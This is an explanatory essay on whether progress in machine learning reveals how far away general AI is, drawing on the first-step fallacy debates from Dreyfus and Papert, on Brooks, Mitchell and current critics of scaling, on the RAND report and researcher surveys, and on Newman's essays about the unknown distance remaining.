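# Can progress in machine learning show how far away general AI is?

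## Direction, speed, distance and route: what is being asked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions vary, and forecasts of when it will arrive depend on which one is used. AI systems have improved quickly on many measures, but researchers have not agreed on which steps toward AGI remain or their rough order. Some people therefore see the improvements as a sign that AGI is near, while others doubt that they lead to AGI at all.

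Most of the argument now concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to answer, reason and act. Developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) with much the same method. A paradigm is a family of methods that a field builds on, such as deep learning, and one recurring dispute is whether AGI needs a new one. Researchers track progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing systems.

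### A line that ends in AGI

In the summer of 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the Washington Post that almost all progress in AI so far had gone into narrow tasks and had little to do with AGI. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, attacked the article in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* and argued that superintelligent AI would be "an entirely new class of actor". A reader called Souf cited that phrase and asked why current lines of progress should produce AGI if it would be something completely new. To Souf, talk of rapid progress seemed to put every advance on "some sort of line that ends in AGI", which felt like sleight of hand.

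Alexander printed the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. He replied that he thought the path to AGI was "pretty straight", though he granted that many smart people disagreed. He reasoned that human brains closely resemble rat brains but are much bigger, so enlarging a working brain seems to yield human intelligence. He saw AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and GPT, OpenAI's language model, as similar combinations of a general ability to learn, a way of pointing it at a problem, and a lot of training data. OpenAI had used the same approach to produce essays, music and pictures, without a separate breakthrough for each.

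He also listed the advantages people still had over machines. The human nervous system was better than any robot body at extracting training data from the world, and people learned chess or walking from far fewer attempts. He thought a bigger network might close the second gap. Human motivation and attention puzzled him more, and he said they were the most likely to require a paradigm shift.

The brain comparison is some evidence, because it shows that at least one kind of learning system became generally intelligent as it grew. It doesn't show that artificial networks share whatever makes enlargement work in mammals, or how much more enlargement is needed.

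Alexander was much less sure about timing. Souf had also asked why the odds of AGI within, say, fifty years should be tens of percent rather than millionths of a percent. Alexander pointed to AI Impacts, a research group that estimates how capable computers were in past decades and extends the trend to find the year they reach the human level. He wrote that the lines usually reach that level around the middle of this century, but that someone first has to define "capable" in a way that puts computers and people on one scale. He had only these lines to help him estimate how long AGI would take at the present rate of progress, and he settled for roughly even odds.

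### Four questions and a drive north

This exchange mixes four questions. Direction concerns whether a given advance brings systems closer to AGI at all. Speed is how fast their measured performance rises, and distance is how much remains to be achieved, whatever the present speed. Route concerns which methods and discoveries would lead to AGI, and whether current methods can get there. Acemoglu denied that current advances bring systems closer to AGI. Souf doubted both the direction and the route, while Alexander accepted both but found that he couldn't derive a date from speed alone.

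A driver is heading north at 60 kilometres an hour toward a city that she knows is in that direction. She will arrive in two hours if the city is 120 kilometres away and in twenty if it is 1,200 kilometres away, but her compass and speedometer show the same readings in both cases. The remaining time is the remaining distance divided by the speed, *t* = *D*/*v*, so she cannot calculate it without knowing the distance.

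Not knowing the distance matters less if progress accelerates. Suppose some measured ability doubles every year and AGI requires *F* times the present level. The wait is then log₂ *F* years, or three years if *F* is 8 and about ten if *F* is 1,000. Even a large error in *F* changes the estimate by only a few years, which is one reason people who trust exponential trends worry less about how far there is to go. But they still need some value for *F*, and AGI has to correspond to some level of the measured ability.

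The road may also run north for hours and stop at a river with no bridge. The driver's straight-line distance to the city shrinks throughout the drive, but at the river she has to turn back and look for another road.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made this point with an analogy about towers. Imagine a Stone Age man who stacks rocks and then has a vision of the Burj Khalifa. He might think he only needs many more rocks, but rock has the wrong material properties for such a tall spire, however much he piles up. He would need high-strength steel, algebra, theories of mechanics and the chemistry of iron ore, which at first seems unrelated to tall buildings. He can measure his speed in rocks per day, and he has some idea of the distance because he has seen the finished tower, but he doesn't know the route. Critics of AGI forecasts use the term "first-step fallacy" for treating early success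 as evidence that the last step will succeed too. The analogy's obvious weakness is that everybody knows the limits of rock, while people dispute whether LLMs have a limit of that sort.

### Whether the trajectory continues, and where it points

Professional forecasters draw a similar distinction. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (April 2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, split what they call arguably the central disagreement in the field into two questions. The first is whether the current trajectory will continue, with scaling still delivering gains at the largest sizes. The second is whether that trajectory leads to general intelligence, which depends on whether the abilities that scaling delivers will be sufficient for it.

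Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) drafted most of the report's text, directed by human researchers who reviewed, fact-checked and revised it. The researchers disclose this and say they corrected wrong or non-existent citations and overstated claims. The report synthesizes other people's work, so its summaries are worth checking against the originals, which matters in one case below.

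The first half of RAND's question is about future speed, and the second half is about direction and route. Sarma and colleagues say both halves concern the distance between present systems and AGI. But someone could answer yes to both and still have no date for AGI, because a trajectory can continue and lead toward AGI whether ten doublings remain or thirty.

There is more data on speed than on direction, distance or route. According to Sarma and colleagues, the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about four- to sixfold a year since 2010. On Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a benchmark of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored about 44 percent in 2020, and several models had passed 86 percent by 2024. But people on both sides of the dispute expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so further rises would do little to settle it. Sarma and colleagues would find it most informative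 to see whether models trained in single runs costing $10 billion or more reason well on unfamiliar kinds of problem, handle cause and effect, and stay coherent over long chains of steps.

A more pessimistic view is that present systems might be able neither to reach AGI nor to invent designs that could, so people would have to find those designs themselves. People who expect scaling to be enough forecast AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while those who think new ideas are needed give dates from the mid-2030s to the 2050s or later.

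### The goal moves with the definition

The distance also depends on how general AI is defined. Sarma and colleagues mostly use "AGI" to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, but they list many other definitions. One requires matching the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and another requires automating nearly all AI research. "Transformative AI" is defined by its consequences, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution.

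Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI systems with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. By their scoring, GPT-4 reached 27 percent of AGI, and GPT-5, released about two and a half years later, reached 57 percent. These scores resemble a measure of distance, but a date projected from them assumes that every point is equally hard to gain. On that assumption, the same pace would bring the score to 100 percent about three and a half years after GPT-5. The scoring also found critical deficits in basic areas such as long-term memory, and nobody knows whether the missing points will take only as much effort as the earlier ones.

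Forecasters may also have different events in mind. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 might mean the first capable system in a laboratory, while an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 is describing a change in the wider economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that both could be right.

The most striking gap comes from a survey that the RAND report cites. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report predictions that 2,778 AI researchers gave in October 2023. Some of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast reached a 50 percent chance in 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which the survey team calls full automation of labor, and there the combined forecast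 reached 50 percent in 2116. RAND calls these years medians. Strictly, each is the year in which the average of the respondents' probability curves crosses the halfway mark. (Newer surveys, with other definitions, give other medians.)

The sixty-nine-year gap is strange, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for it. The gap also exceeded sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. Sarma and colleagues offer the explanation that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but both survey questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," which counts against this explanation.

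An earlier preprint under the same title, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), raises the possibility that some respondents ignored that instruction, and that people picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks". The lead-in to the questions also differed. The occupations group first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

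Forecasts can differ even under a single definition. For machines that beat people at every task, respondents who named a year for each given probability put the 50 percent point 17 years away, while those who named a probability for each given year put it 34 years away. Because phrasing alone can shift the answer this much, 2047 and 2116 are poor measurements of distance, but they do show that quoting an AGI forecast without its definition can mislead.

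Grace and colleagues also tried to estimate distance more directly. They asked respondents what share of the progress toward human level in their own area had happened since they started working in it, then projected that pace forward. Someone who had worked in a field for five years and thought it had covered a fifth of the way in that time would be projected to need another twenty. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about all tasks and far below the 93 years for all occupations. The result is less reassuring because respondents had no way of knowing how much progress was needed in total and had to guess from the part they had seen. Human level in one area of AI is also well short of AGI.

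Some people expect general AI without knowing the route to it. *Where is the AGI Roadmap?*, an entry in an essay contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, states that there is "currently no roadmap from narrow to general AI" but still expects AGI, partly because the human brain is a working example to learn from.

Opinions fall roughly into four groups. Some researchers think current methods may never lead to AGI, however well systems score on tests. Others accept that AI is moving toward AGI but deny that anyone can say how far off it is. Trend forecasters believe that the right measure, such as the length of task a system can complete, can show how far away AGI is and when it will arrive. And some people, including the Metaculus essayist, expect AGI on broader grounds, such as the example of the brain or the money and talent at work on the problem, without claiming to know how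 anyone will build it.

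## The view that current methods may be on the wrong route

People who doubt that current methods lead to AGI can accept every reported gain and still suspect that these methods will meet an obstacle they can't overcome before reaching AGI. Their argument goes back to early work on computer translation, long before LLMs.

### The successful first step

In the 1950s, researchers found it fairly easy to build a mechanical dictionary that converted words of one language into words of another. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, later reported that this progress had convinced many of his colleagues that a working translation system was close. They had solved many problems, but those were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard.

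Bar-Hillel made the same complaint about AI as a whole. In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) quotes a talk in which Bar-Hillel described researchers who get a computer to do something new and then treat the remaining steps as "nothing more than an exercise in technical ability". Bar-Hillel thought they were wrong, because learning to do something a little is much easier than going on to do it well. He called the mistake the "fallacy of the successful first step", which Dreyfus shortened to the first-step fallacy.

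Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel's complaint about the distance left to the goal was too generous. He argued that anyone who claims to have taken even an easy first step needs a reason to believe that more such steps would eventually reach the goal. Without that reason, he wrote, the steps "may well be strides in the opposite direction".

His main example was STUDENT, a program by Daniel Bobrow that solved algebra problems written in English. It cut sentences at cue words such as "times", "of" and "equals", treated the pieces as unknowns and tried to set up equations it could solve. If that failed, it cut the sentences differently. In the phrase "the number of times I went to the movies", it treated "times" as a multiplication sign and multiplied "number of" by "I went to the movies". Bobrow called the program a first step toward communicating with computers in natural language. Marvin Minsky,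 who led the AI group at MIT, went further and wrote that it "understands English".

Ordinary language is hard for a machine largely because it is ambiguous. In an algebra problem, most of the ambiguity disappears because the right reading is the one that gives solvable equations. Bobrow chose algebra problems partly for this reason. Dreyfus concluded that STUDENT's success was no evidence either way about whether machines could understand language, since the program never had to deal with the ambiguity of ordinary language.

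Dreyfus found a similar gap in a program by Ross Quillian that stored definitions of 50 to 60 words. Minsky estimated that the program held a few hundred facts and that "great intelligence" would need a million facts. Dreyfus asked whether the stored data grew linearly or exponentially as Quillian added definitions, which nobody had published. If the growth was linear, reaching a million facts would just take more work, but if it was exponential, no computer could ever hold them, and the problem would not have been visible in the small program.

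### The hill, the tree and the Moon

The argument is best known through two images. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus compared AI researchers to a person hypnotized by the Moon who is inching up the last branches of a tree. A later version, about a monkey, seems to come from his brother Stuart, an engineer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes a 2012 paper in which Hubert credits Stuart with the remark that the first monkey to climb a tree might as well claim "progress towards landing on the moon". White (2019), in *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”*, gives a slightly different wording and cites a 2007 paper by Hubert.

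In 2012 Hubert Dreyfus also compared progress in AI to climbing a hill, which gives the climber no assurance that he will reach the sky if he keeps going. The hill has a top, and the lower slopes don't show him where it is.

### The missing premise

The argument can be written out as follows:

1. Current methods have had partial success at tasks that take intelligence.
2. Partial success is a good reason to expect full success only if the remaining problems are like the ones already solved.
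3. Nobody has shown that they are.
4. So the success so far is not a good reason to expect that current methods will reach AGI.

This takes away one reason for optimism, but it doesn't show that the optimists are wrong. Plenty of long projects succeeded although nobody could have proved at the start that the later problems would resemble the earlier ones. To conclude that current methods are on the wrong route, a critic needs another premise:

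5. An obstacle of a different kind lies ahead, and more of the same methods will not get past it.

Even the modest conclusion needs some care, because success can be evidence without being proof. Call the route "open" if current methods can reach AGI and "blocked" if they can't. By Bayes' rule, a new result multiplies the odds that the route is open by

*P*(result | open) / *P*(result | blocked).

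Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that current methods can lead to general AI. A result that had a 90 percent chance of happening if they can, and an 80 percent chance if they can't, raises her estimate to about 53 percent. If the result had only a 10 percent chance of happening if they can't, her estimate rises to 90 percent. Early progress is therefore nearly worthless as evidence if it would look the same either way. Critics who want their doubts to be testable have to say in advance what systems built with current methods would be unable to do if those doubts are right.

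Dreyfus thought the obstacle was that digital computers had to store isolated facts and look them up by rules, whereas people seem to avoid this by taking in a situation as a whole. For example, a person who hears a sentence in context usually doesn't have to rule out its other possible meanings, because they don't come to mind. He saw the lack of follow-up to programs like STUDENT as a sign that the method itself was wrong.

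That diagnosis fits the programs Dreyfus studied better than it fits LLMs. An LLM runs on digital hardware, but nobody writes its facts into it as separate entries with rules for finding them. In an endnote, Dreyfus conceded that his arguments about rule-based programs did not rule out that a sufficiently complex neural network might be able to learn. Yet he called enthusiasm for the perceptron, an early neural network, "a perfect illustration of the first step fallacy". Mitchell describes the perceptron as a rudimentary precursor of today's deep networks. The people who made extravagant claims for it in 1960 may still have been reasoning badly, but their approach led to a great deal of later progress. Showing that someone has committed the first-step fallacy therefore doesn't show that their approach will fail.

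### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician in the MIT group, answered Dreyfus's earlier papers in a long and often rude draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He separated three claims that he thought Dreyfus had conflated: that computers have some limit in principle, that AI research had stagnated, and, most boldly, that the limit lay close to what programs could already do.

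Papert replied that knowing a limit exists doesn't help researchers unless someone can say where it is. Computers can't draw a round square, but people can't either. He also thought that outsiders mistook a maturing field for a stagnant one. The aviation pioneers built and flew whole aircraft, while the engineers working on supersonic airliners each handled a specialized problem and couldn't have built an aircraft alone. An observer who counted only new flying machines would have thought progress was slowing.

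Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. While one of his papers was in press, Papert arranged a game between him and Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. Papert thought Dreyfus had two bad options. If he dismissed the program because it wasn't a world champion, he was only denying that computers would be superhuman. If he admitted he was wrong about chess, his method for deciding what computers can't do had failed, and nobody should trust it elsewhere.

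Papert saw the same shifting standard in Dreyfus's example of a bet on a horse race. Dreyfus pointed out that a horse might be allergic to goldenrod or its jockey might have just fought with the owner. A machine that left out such facts to finish its calculation would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert answered that most people would too, because nobody takes everything into account.

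Papert's most important objection today is that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from what Papert called "the puny machines of the first decade". Papert complained that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Even if a task was too much for the computers of the 1960s, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage it.

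Papert was right that capacity matters, and this is a good reply to anyone who infers a permanent barrier from the failure of a small program. But it doesn't show that larger programs of the same sort would become generally intelligent, and the programs he was defending mostly didn't. Rule-based systems kept failing in situations their designers hadn't planned for, as Mitchell recounts, and most researchers eventually moved to neural networks, so Dreyfus had reason to distrust the rule-based approach.

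Papert himself helped to establish one well-supported obstacle. In *Perceptrons* (1969), he and Minsky proved that simple networks of that type could solve only a limited range of problems. The standard textbook illustration is a single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should switch on when exactly one input is 1. The unit switches on when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *θ*. It needs *w*₁ > *θ* and *w*₂ > *θ* to respond correctly to each input alone, and *θ* ≥ 0 to stay off when both inputs are 0. These conditions make *w*₁ + *w*₂ greater than 2*θ*, and therefore greater than *θ*, so a unit that meets them also switches on when both inputs are 1, however it is trained.

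A second layer of units can, however. The obstacle was permanent for the single-layer design, but the design that overcame it was still a neural network. Whether premise 5 is true may therefore depend on how much a method can change before critics stop calling it "current".

### Mitchell's continuum and Brooks's aircraft

Mitchell, writing in the era of deep learning, lists the first-step fallacy as the first of four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. She describes it as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples of systems that people hailed as first steps include IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3.

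Another of her four fallacies, the tendency to think that what is hard for people is hard in general, shows why the continuum is difficult to measure. Machines mastered chess and Go while they still struggled to walk down a crowded pavement. The roboticist Hans Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had about a billion years to refine perception and movement, so people do both well without noticing how complicated they are. If he is right, beating a grandmaster doesn't put a machine far above a one-year-old on a single scale of intelligence.

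Mitchell, like Dreyfus, identifies common sense as the unexpected obstacle. She adds evidence that deep networks often learn shortcuts, statistical associations that give correct answers on the training data for the wrong reasons and then fail elsewhere. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can also make a network misclassify it. She infers that these systems don't understand their data in the human sense. But she says it is still a matter of debate whether more layers and data would be enough "or whether something more fundamental is missing".

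Some of Mitchell's examples are out of date. In 2021 she counted carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and LLMs now do it fluently for hours. A defender of scaling can say that more of the same methods overcame an obstacle that was supposedly beyond them. Critics can still use her point about shortcuts to reply that a fluent conversation may not require the understanding that people bring to one.

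The roboticist Rodney Brooks compares AI with flight in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, a blog post from about 2020. He writes that from 1956 researchers got off the ground in balloons, kites and gliders, and that deep learning then gave them the equivalent of an engine light enough for powered flight. He expects this technology to transform the world as aircraft did. But he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which even a better aircraft will never do. That takes rockets, which share some technology with aircraft but work on different principles.

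Brooks adds that nobody knows how deep the "gravity well" is. At a fixed density, a planet's surface gravity is proportional to its diameter. He thinks today's chemical rockets probably couldn't reach orbit from an Earth twice as wide, and that chemical rockets might never do so from one four times as wide.

The speed needed to escape a planet of fixed density grows in proportion to its diameter, and under the rocket equation, the ratio of a rocket's fuelled mass to its empty mass grows exponentially with the speed it must reach. To escape Earth, at 11.2 kilometres a second, an idealized rocket with an exhaust speed of 4.5 kilometres a second needs a mass ratio of about 12. On an Earth twice as wide it needs about 145, and on one four times as wide, more than 20,000. An engineer who knew how rockets worked but not the size of her planet could misjudge the required mass ratio by a factor of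 a thousand. Similarly, researchers could find the right route to general AI and still not know how far away it is.

Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy to fit them. The analogy explains premise 5 very well but gives no evidence for it. A winged aircraft can't reach the Moon because wings need air and there is none in space, but nobody has identified a comparable obstacle for deep learning.

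A reader commented under the post that the space between Earth and Moon is empty, while many useful systems and partial minds might lie between present AI and the human level. The reader preferred to compare AI to organic chemistry, where chemists gradually made more and more complicated molecules of living things, which people had once thought required a vital force. If AI develops in a similar way, a partial success can be a component of the final system, whereas a better tree-climbing technique could never be a component of a Moon rocket.

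In an earlier essay, Brooks (2017) wrote of AGI that "of course this is possible in principle", though people may not be clever enough to work out how to build it. He thought it was much further off than many commentators did.

### What LLMs may be missing

Several prominent AI researchers now make a more specific version of this case. They agree that LLMs deal poorly with unfamiliar situations but disagree about the cause.

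Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that an LLM can learn how the physical world behaves by predicting text. He points out that a small child has taken in at least as much data through its eyes as a large LLM gets from its training text. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) he proposed systems built around a world model, which predicts the consequences of possible actions so that the system can plan. The world model would predict an abstract description that leaves out unpredictable detail, rather than every pixel of a video. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that works on this approach.

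Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks current methods fall short because they lack symbols. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he argued for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, stored knowledge and a way of reasoning over both. A program that adds two numbers works even for numbers nobody has tried, because it operates on variables, whereas a network trained on examples may fail on inputs very different from them. In 2025 he argued that the newest models supported his case, because they did better when they could write and run ordinary computer code. Their developers could reply that giving an LLM a tool doesn't mean abandoning the LLM approach.

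François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, thinks researchers confuse skill with intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By that definition, training a system on more data can make it more skilled without making it more intelligent. Chollet wants systems that assemble a new program for each problem, using a neural network to guide the search for that program. Scores on his puzzles have since risen steeply, and he has credited the early gains more to methods that let a model search or adapt while it works on a problem than to larger training runs.

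Ilya Sutskever is the least likely of the four to object to scaling, since he helped lead it as a co-founder of OpenAI. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the age of scaling was giving way to another age of research. He thought that models generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that another student who does well after 100 hours would probably have the better career. He thinks neural networks need a better principle of learning, but he doesn't reject them. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was about 5 to 20 years away.

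These proposals don't fit together very well. LeCun wants models to learn from different data and predict something different, while Marcus wants mechanisms that deep networks don't naturally have. Chollet wants systems that search for programs, and Sutskever may be satisfied with neural networks that learn better. Researchers with very different theories all report the same weakness, which is decent evidence that something is missing. But they disagree about the cause, which is a reason to doubt each proposed fix, and also to doubt that LLMs could never acquire the missing ability through further training. Even if general AI does need a new idea, somebody may find one soon.

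The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, surveyed researchers for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 respondents, 76 percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Sceptics often cite this figure, which shows that doubt about scaling is common in the field.

The survey question was only about scaling up what already existed. A researcher who expected AGI in 2030 from LLMs plus one new idea could answer "unlikely", and so could someone who expected it never to arrive. We therefore can't infer from the result when respondents expected AGI. The result also doesn't show that 76 percent think LLMs are the wrong direction, since scaling could be necessary without being enough. The respondents answered before the systems of late 2025 and 2026 came out.

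### The claim that general AI is impossible

The most extreme version of this view is that no computer can ever have general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith defend this claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), having first set it out in a 2022 book. If they are right, no benchmark result can show that AGI is getting closer.

They reason that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence, they say, comes from a complex system, meaning one that evolves, never settles into equilibrium, depends on its context and has no fixed set of possible states. Mathematics can model such systems only partly and for limited purposes, so they conclude that no program can reproduce the behaviour of one as a whole, however fast the computer is.

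The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one case followed for long enough equals the average across all possible cases. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player's long-run growth factor is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.949, per round, so nearly everyone loses about 5 percent a round in the long run. After 100 rounds, the average fortune has grown about 130-fold, while a player with equal numbers of wins and losses has about 0.5 percent of her starting money.

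The standard assumption in machine learning is that the data a system meets in use will come from the same distribution as its training data. Under that assumption, low training error gives some assurance about later performance. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assurance never holds, because human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations from outside the old distribution. A fixed benchmark can't test how a system handles such situations, because it is itself a sample from a fixed distribution.

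But a system can work well under changed conditions even without a theorem guaranteeing that it will. The gamble is also easy to model despite being non-ergodic, since a few lines of code can simulate it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that the simple example doesn't generalize to real complex systems. If so, their argument needs further claims about organisms, because non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish it.

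People who hold this view concede that flawed benchmarks don't prove AGI impossible, since a bad test of an ability doesn't show that the ability is absent. They also concede that models keep making measurable, if smaller, gains on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data. They predict that machines would fail tests whose material is constantly renewed. This prediction makes part of their view testable, though no finite series of failures could prove that every future machine will fail.

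The usual reply, as Landgrebe and Smith set it out, is that the brain is a finite physical system that changes according to physical laws. By a principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, a universal computer can simulate any such system, and for quantum systems this means a quantum computer. So a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, but they answer that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require equations and starting conditions that nobody could obtain. They estimate that the simulation would have to specify the quantum state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They add that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one path through an open-ended world.

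This is a reasonable answer to the few people who plan to build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle. But an engineer needs a machine that copes with new situations about as well as a person does, and it needn't go through the same states as any particular brain. Landgrebe and Smith say that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, since intoxication or partial damage impairs human thought. Their claim that AGI is impossible depends on every other design needing the same parts as a brain, but these impairments only show how much brains depend on those parts.

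They also grant that brains respond well to non-ergodic situations without preparation, so at least one physical mechanism can do it. Evolution produced that mechanism without a mathematical model, and they would have to show that no computable mechanism could do the same. The existence of brains is much less of a problem for Dreyfus, who accepted in the 1960s that the brain is an information-processing device that produces intelligent behaviour. He denied only that digital computers could produce it, and the fact that brains work doesn't show whether LLMs are a way to build another one.

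## The view that the direction is right but the distance is unknown

Steve Newman, a software engineer whose start-up Writely became Google Docs, agrees with the optimists that AI is progressing astonishingly fast. But he thinks that AGI may need several more breakthroughs, and that people can't yet see what most of them are.

Newman set out this position around November 2024 in *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay on his blog, Second Thoughts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had recently suggested that AGI might arrive by 2026 or 2027, or after a mild delay, partly because capabilities were rising so fast. Critics thought AI was reaching a plateau and pointed to models that still miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Newman thought both sides were arguing about speed and forgetting distance. He wrote that people imagine AI either as a speedboat crossing a lake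 or as a rowboat whose rower is already tired. He compared it instead to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, because he thought progress was fast but there was a long way to go.

### Tasks that nobody thinks to set

Newman thought general AI was far away because there were so many jobs that nobody could hand to an AI. His examples were keeping a class of eight-year-olds in order, writing a novel with an intricate plot, working out why a team is doing badly, running a marketing campaign from the planning stage and talking over old times with a friend. He expected readers to call most of these cheating, since an AI has no body to put in a classroom and shares no memories with the friend. His point was that people forget such tasks when they judge AI, because AI isn't yet in a position to attempt them.

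Researchers prefer to test AI on tasks that are easy to score, which usually come with all the information needed and have a clear right answer. For example, they test whether a model can pass the bar exam rather than whether it can practise law. Tasks that are easy to score are also the easiest to train an AI on.

Suppose human work consists of 1,000 equally important kinds of task, and researchers test only the 200 that suit present systems. If systems improve from 50 to 90 percent on the tested tasks, they gain only 80 tasks, or 8 percent of the total, even though the scores make general AI look close. The example doesn't show how hard the other 800 are. Systems might fail at all of them, or might already be able to do half of them without anyone having checked.

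Newman's own analogy is a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems likely to win everything else too, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent directly or worked with teammates. The robot turns out to follow preprogrammed plans and can't react to another person's movements. Newman called this line of thought suggestive but admitted that it doesn't prove AGI is far away.

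He had one real example of a hidden requirement. OpenAI's o1 could sustain a long chain of reasoning because of a new training approach, not simply because of greater scale. But the example also helps his opponents, because OpenAI found that approach within 20 months of releasing GPT-4.

### The progress paradox

In *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, 2023), Newman explained why distance is so hard to judge. With some problems, people discover the later difficulties only after dealing with the earlier ones. Solving part of such a problem can therefore increase the estimate of how much is left, and the finish line seems to recede almost as fast as people approach it.

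Cancer research is one of his examples, along with self-driving cars. Researchers first needed drugs that attacked cancer cells, then found that a drug could work for one patient and fail for another. They learned that cancer is many diseases, that drugs have trouble reaching the inside of a solid tumour, and that tumours mutate to evade drugs. Doctors now have treatments that would have seemed miraculous in the 1970s, but cancer is still the second most common cause of death in the United States.

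Chess, by contrast, turned out to be easier than expected. People once assumed that a machine would have to think to play it, since the only chess players they knew were people. Programmers then built good chess programs that had very little to do with general intelligence. Newman thinks people keep "moving the goalposts" for AI because solving a problem shows them why it wasn't the whole problem. He believed GPT-4 had done the same for the Advanced Placement biology exam, an American test for school pupils, by combining shallow reasoning with an enormous store of knowledge.

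The paradox can be made more precise. Suppose researchers can see *n* obstacles, and each one they overcome reveals *k* new ones on average. If *k* is less than 1, the expected total is

*n* + *nk* + *nk*² + … = *n*/(1 − *k*).

Ten visible obstacles then mean an expected total of 20 if *k* is 0.5, and 100 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite. Newman's examples show that *k* is greater than zero in some fields, but not what it is for AGI, and most of the distance depends on *k*.

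He went further and wrote that forecasts based on current capabilities are "always likely to be optimistic". But a forecaster who knows about this bias can correct for it. If her earlier lists contained only half the obstacles that eventually turned up, she can double the number on her current list. After that, she has no reason to expect the next surprise to increase her estimate of the distance rather than reduce it.

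Newman also contrasted his view with a remark by Amodei that human-level AI might be two or three years away. The fuller quotation in *The case for AGI by 2030* shows that Amodei was describing a model that would seem like a generally well-educated person in about an hour of conversation. LLMs arguably reached that point on time, but Newman had a much broader set of abilities in mind, so this doesn't show that he was wrong.

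### The ladder of generality

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use the metaphor of a ladder instead of an ocean. In their book, *AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), each rung of this "ladder of generality" is a way of computing that is "more flexible, and more general, than the previous one". In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they define progress up the ladder as a reduction in the work people must do to get a computer to perform a new task, which lets them get more tasks done with the same work.

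The first steps toward more general machines are easy to recognize. Engineers once had to build a different machine for each kind of calculation, until programmable computers let them change the program instead. With machine learning, they could supply examples rather than write the rules. Pretrained models reduced the number of examples needed for each new task, and today's chatbots often need only a description of the task.

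Narayanan and Kapoor also write that AI's pioneers couldn't see how many steps remained before AGI. The pioneers thought the two big challenges were what we now call hardware and software, so AGI seemed close once they had programmable machines. The organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that we may be in the same position now, because what looks like one remaining step could be several. For example, people often say that AGI only needs a way to learn from few examples. LLMs can already do this for some tasks when the examples are in the prompt, but there may be no single method that works for all tasks.

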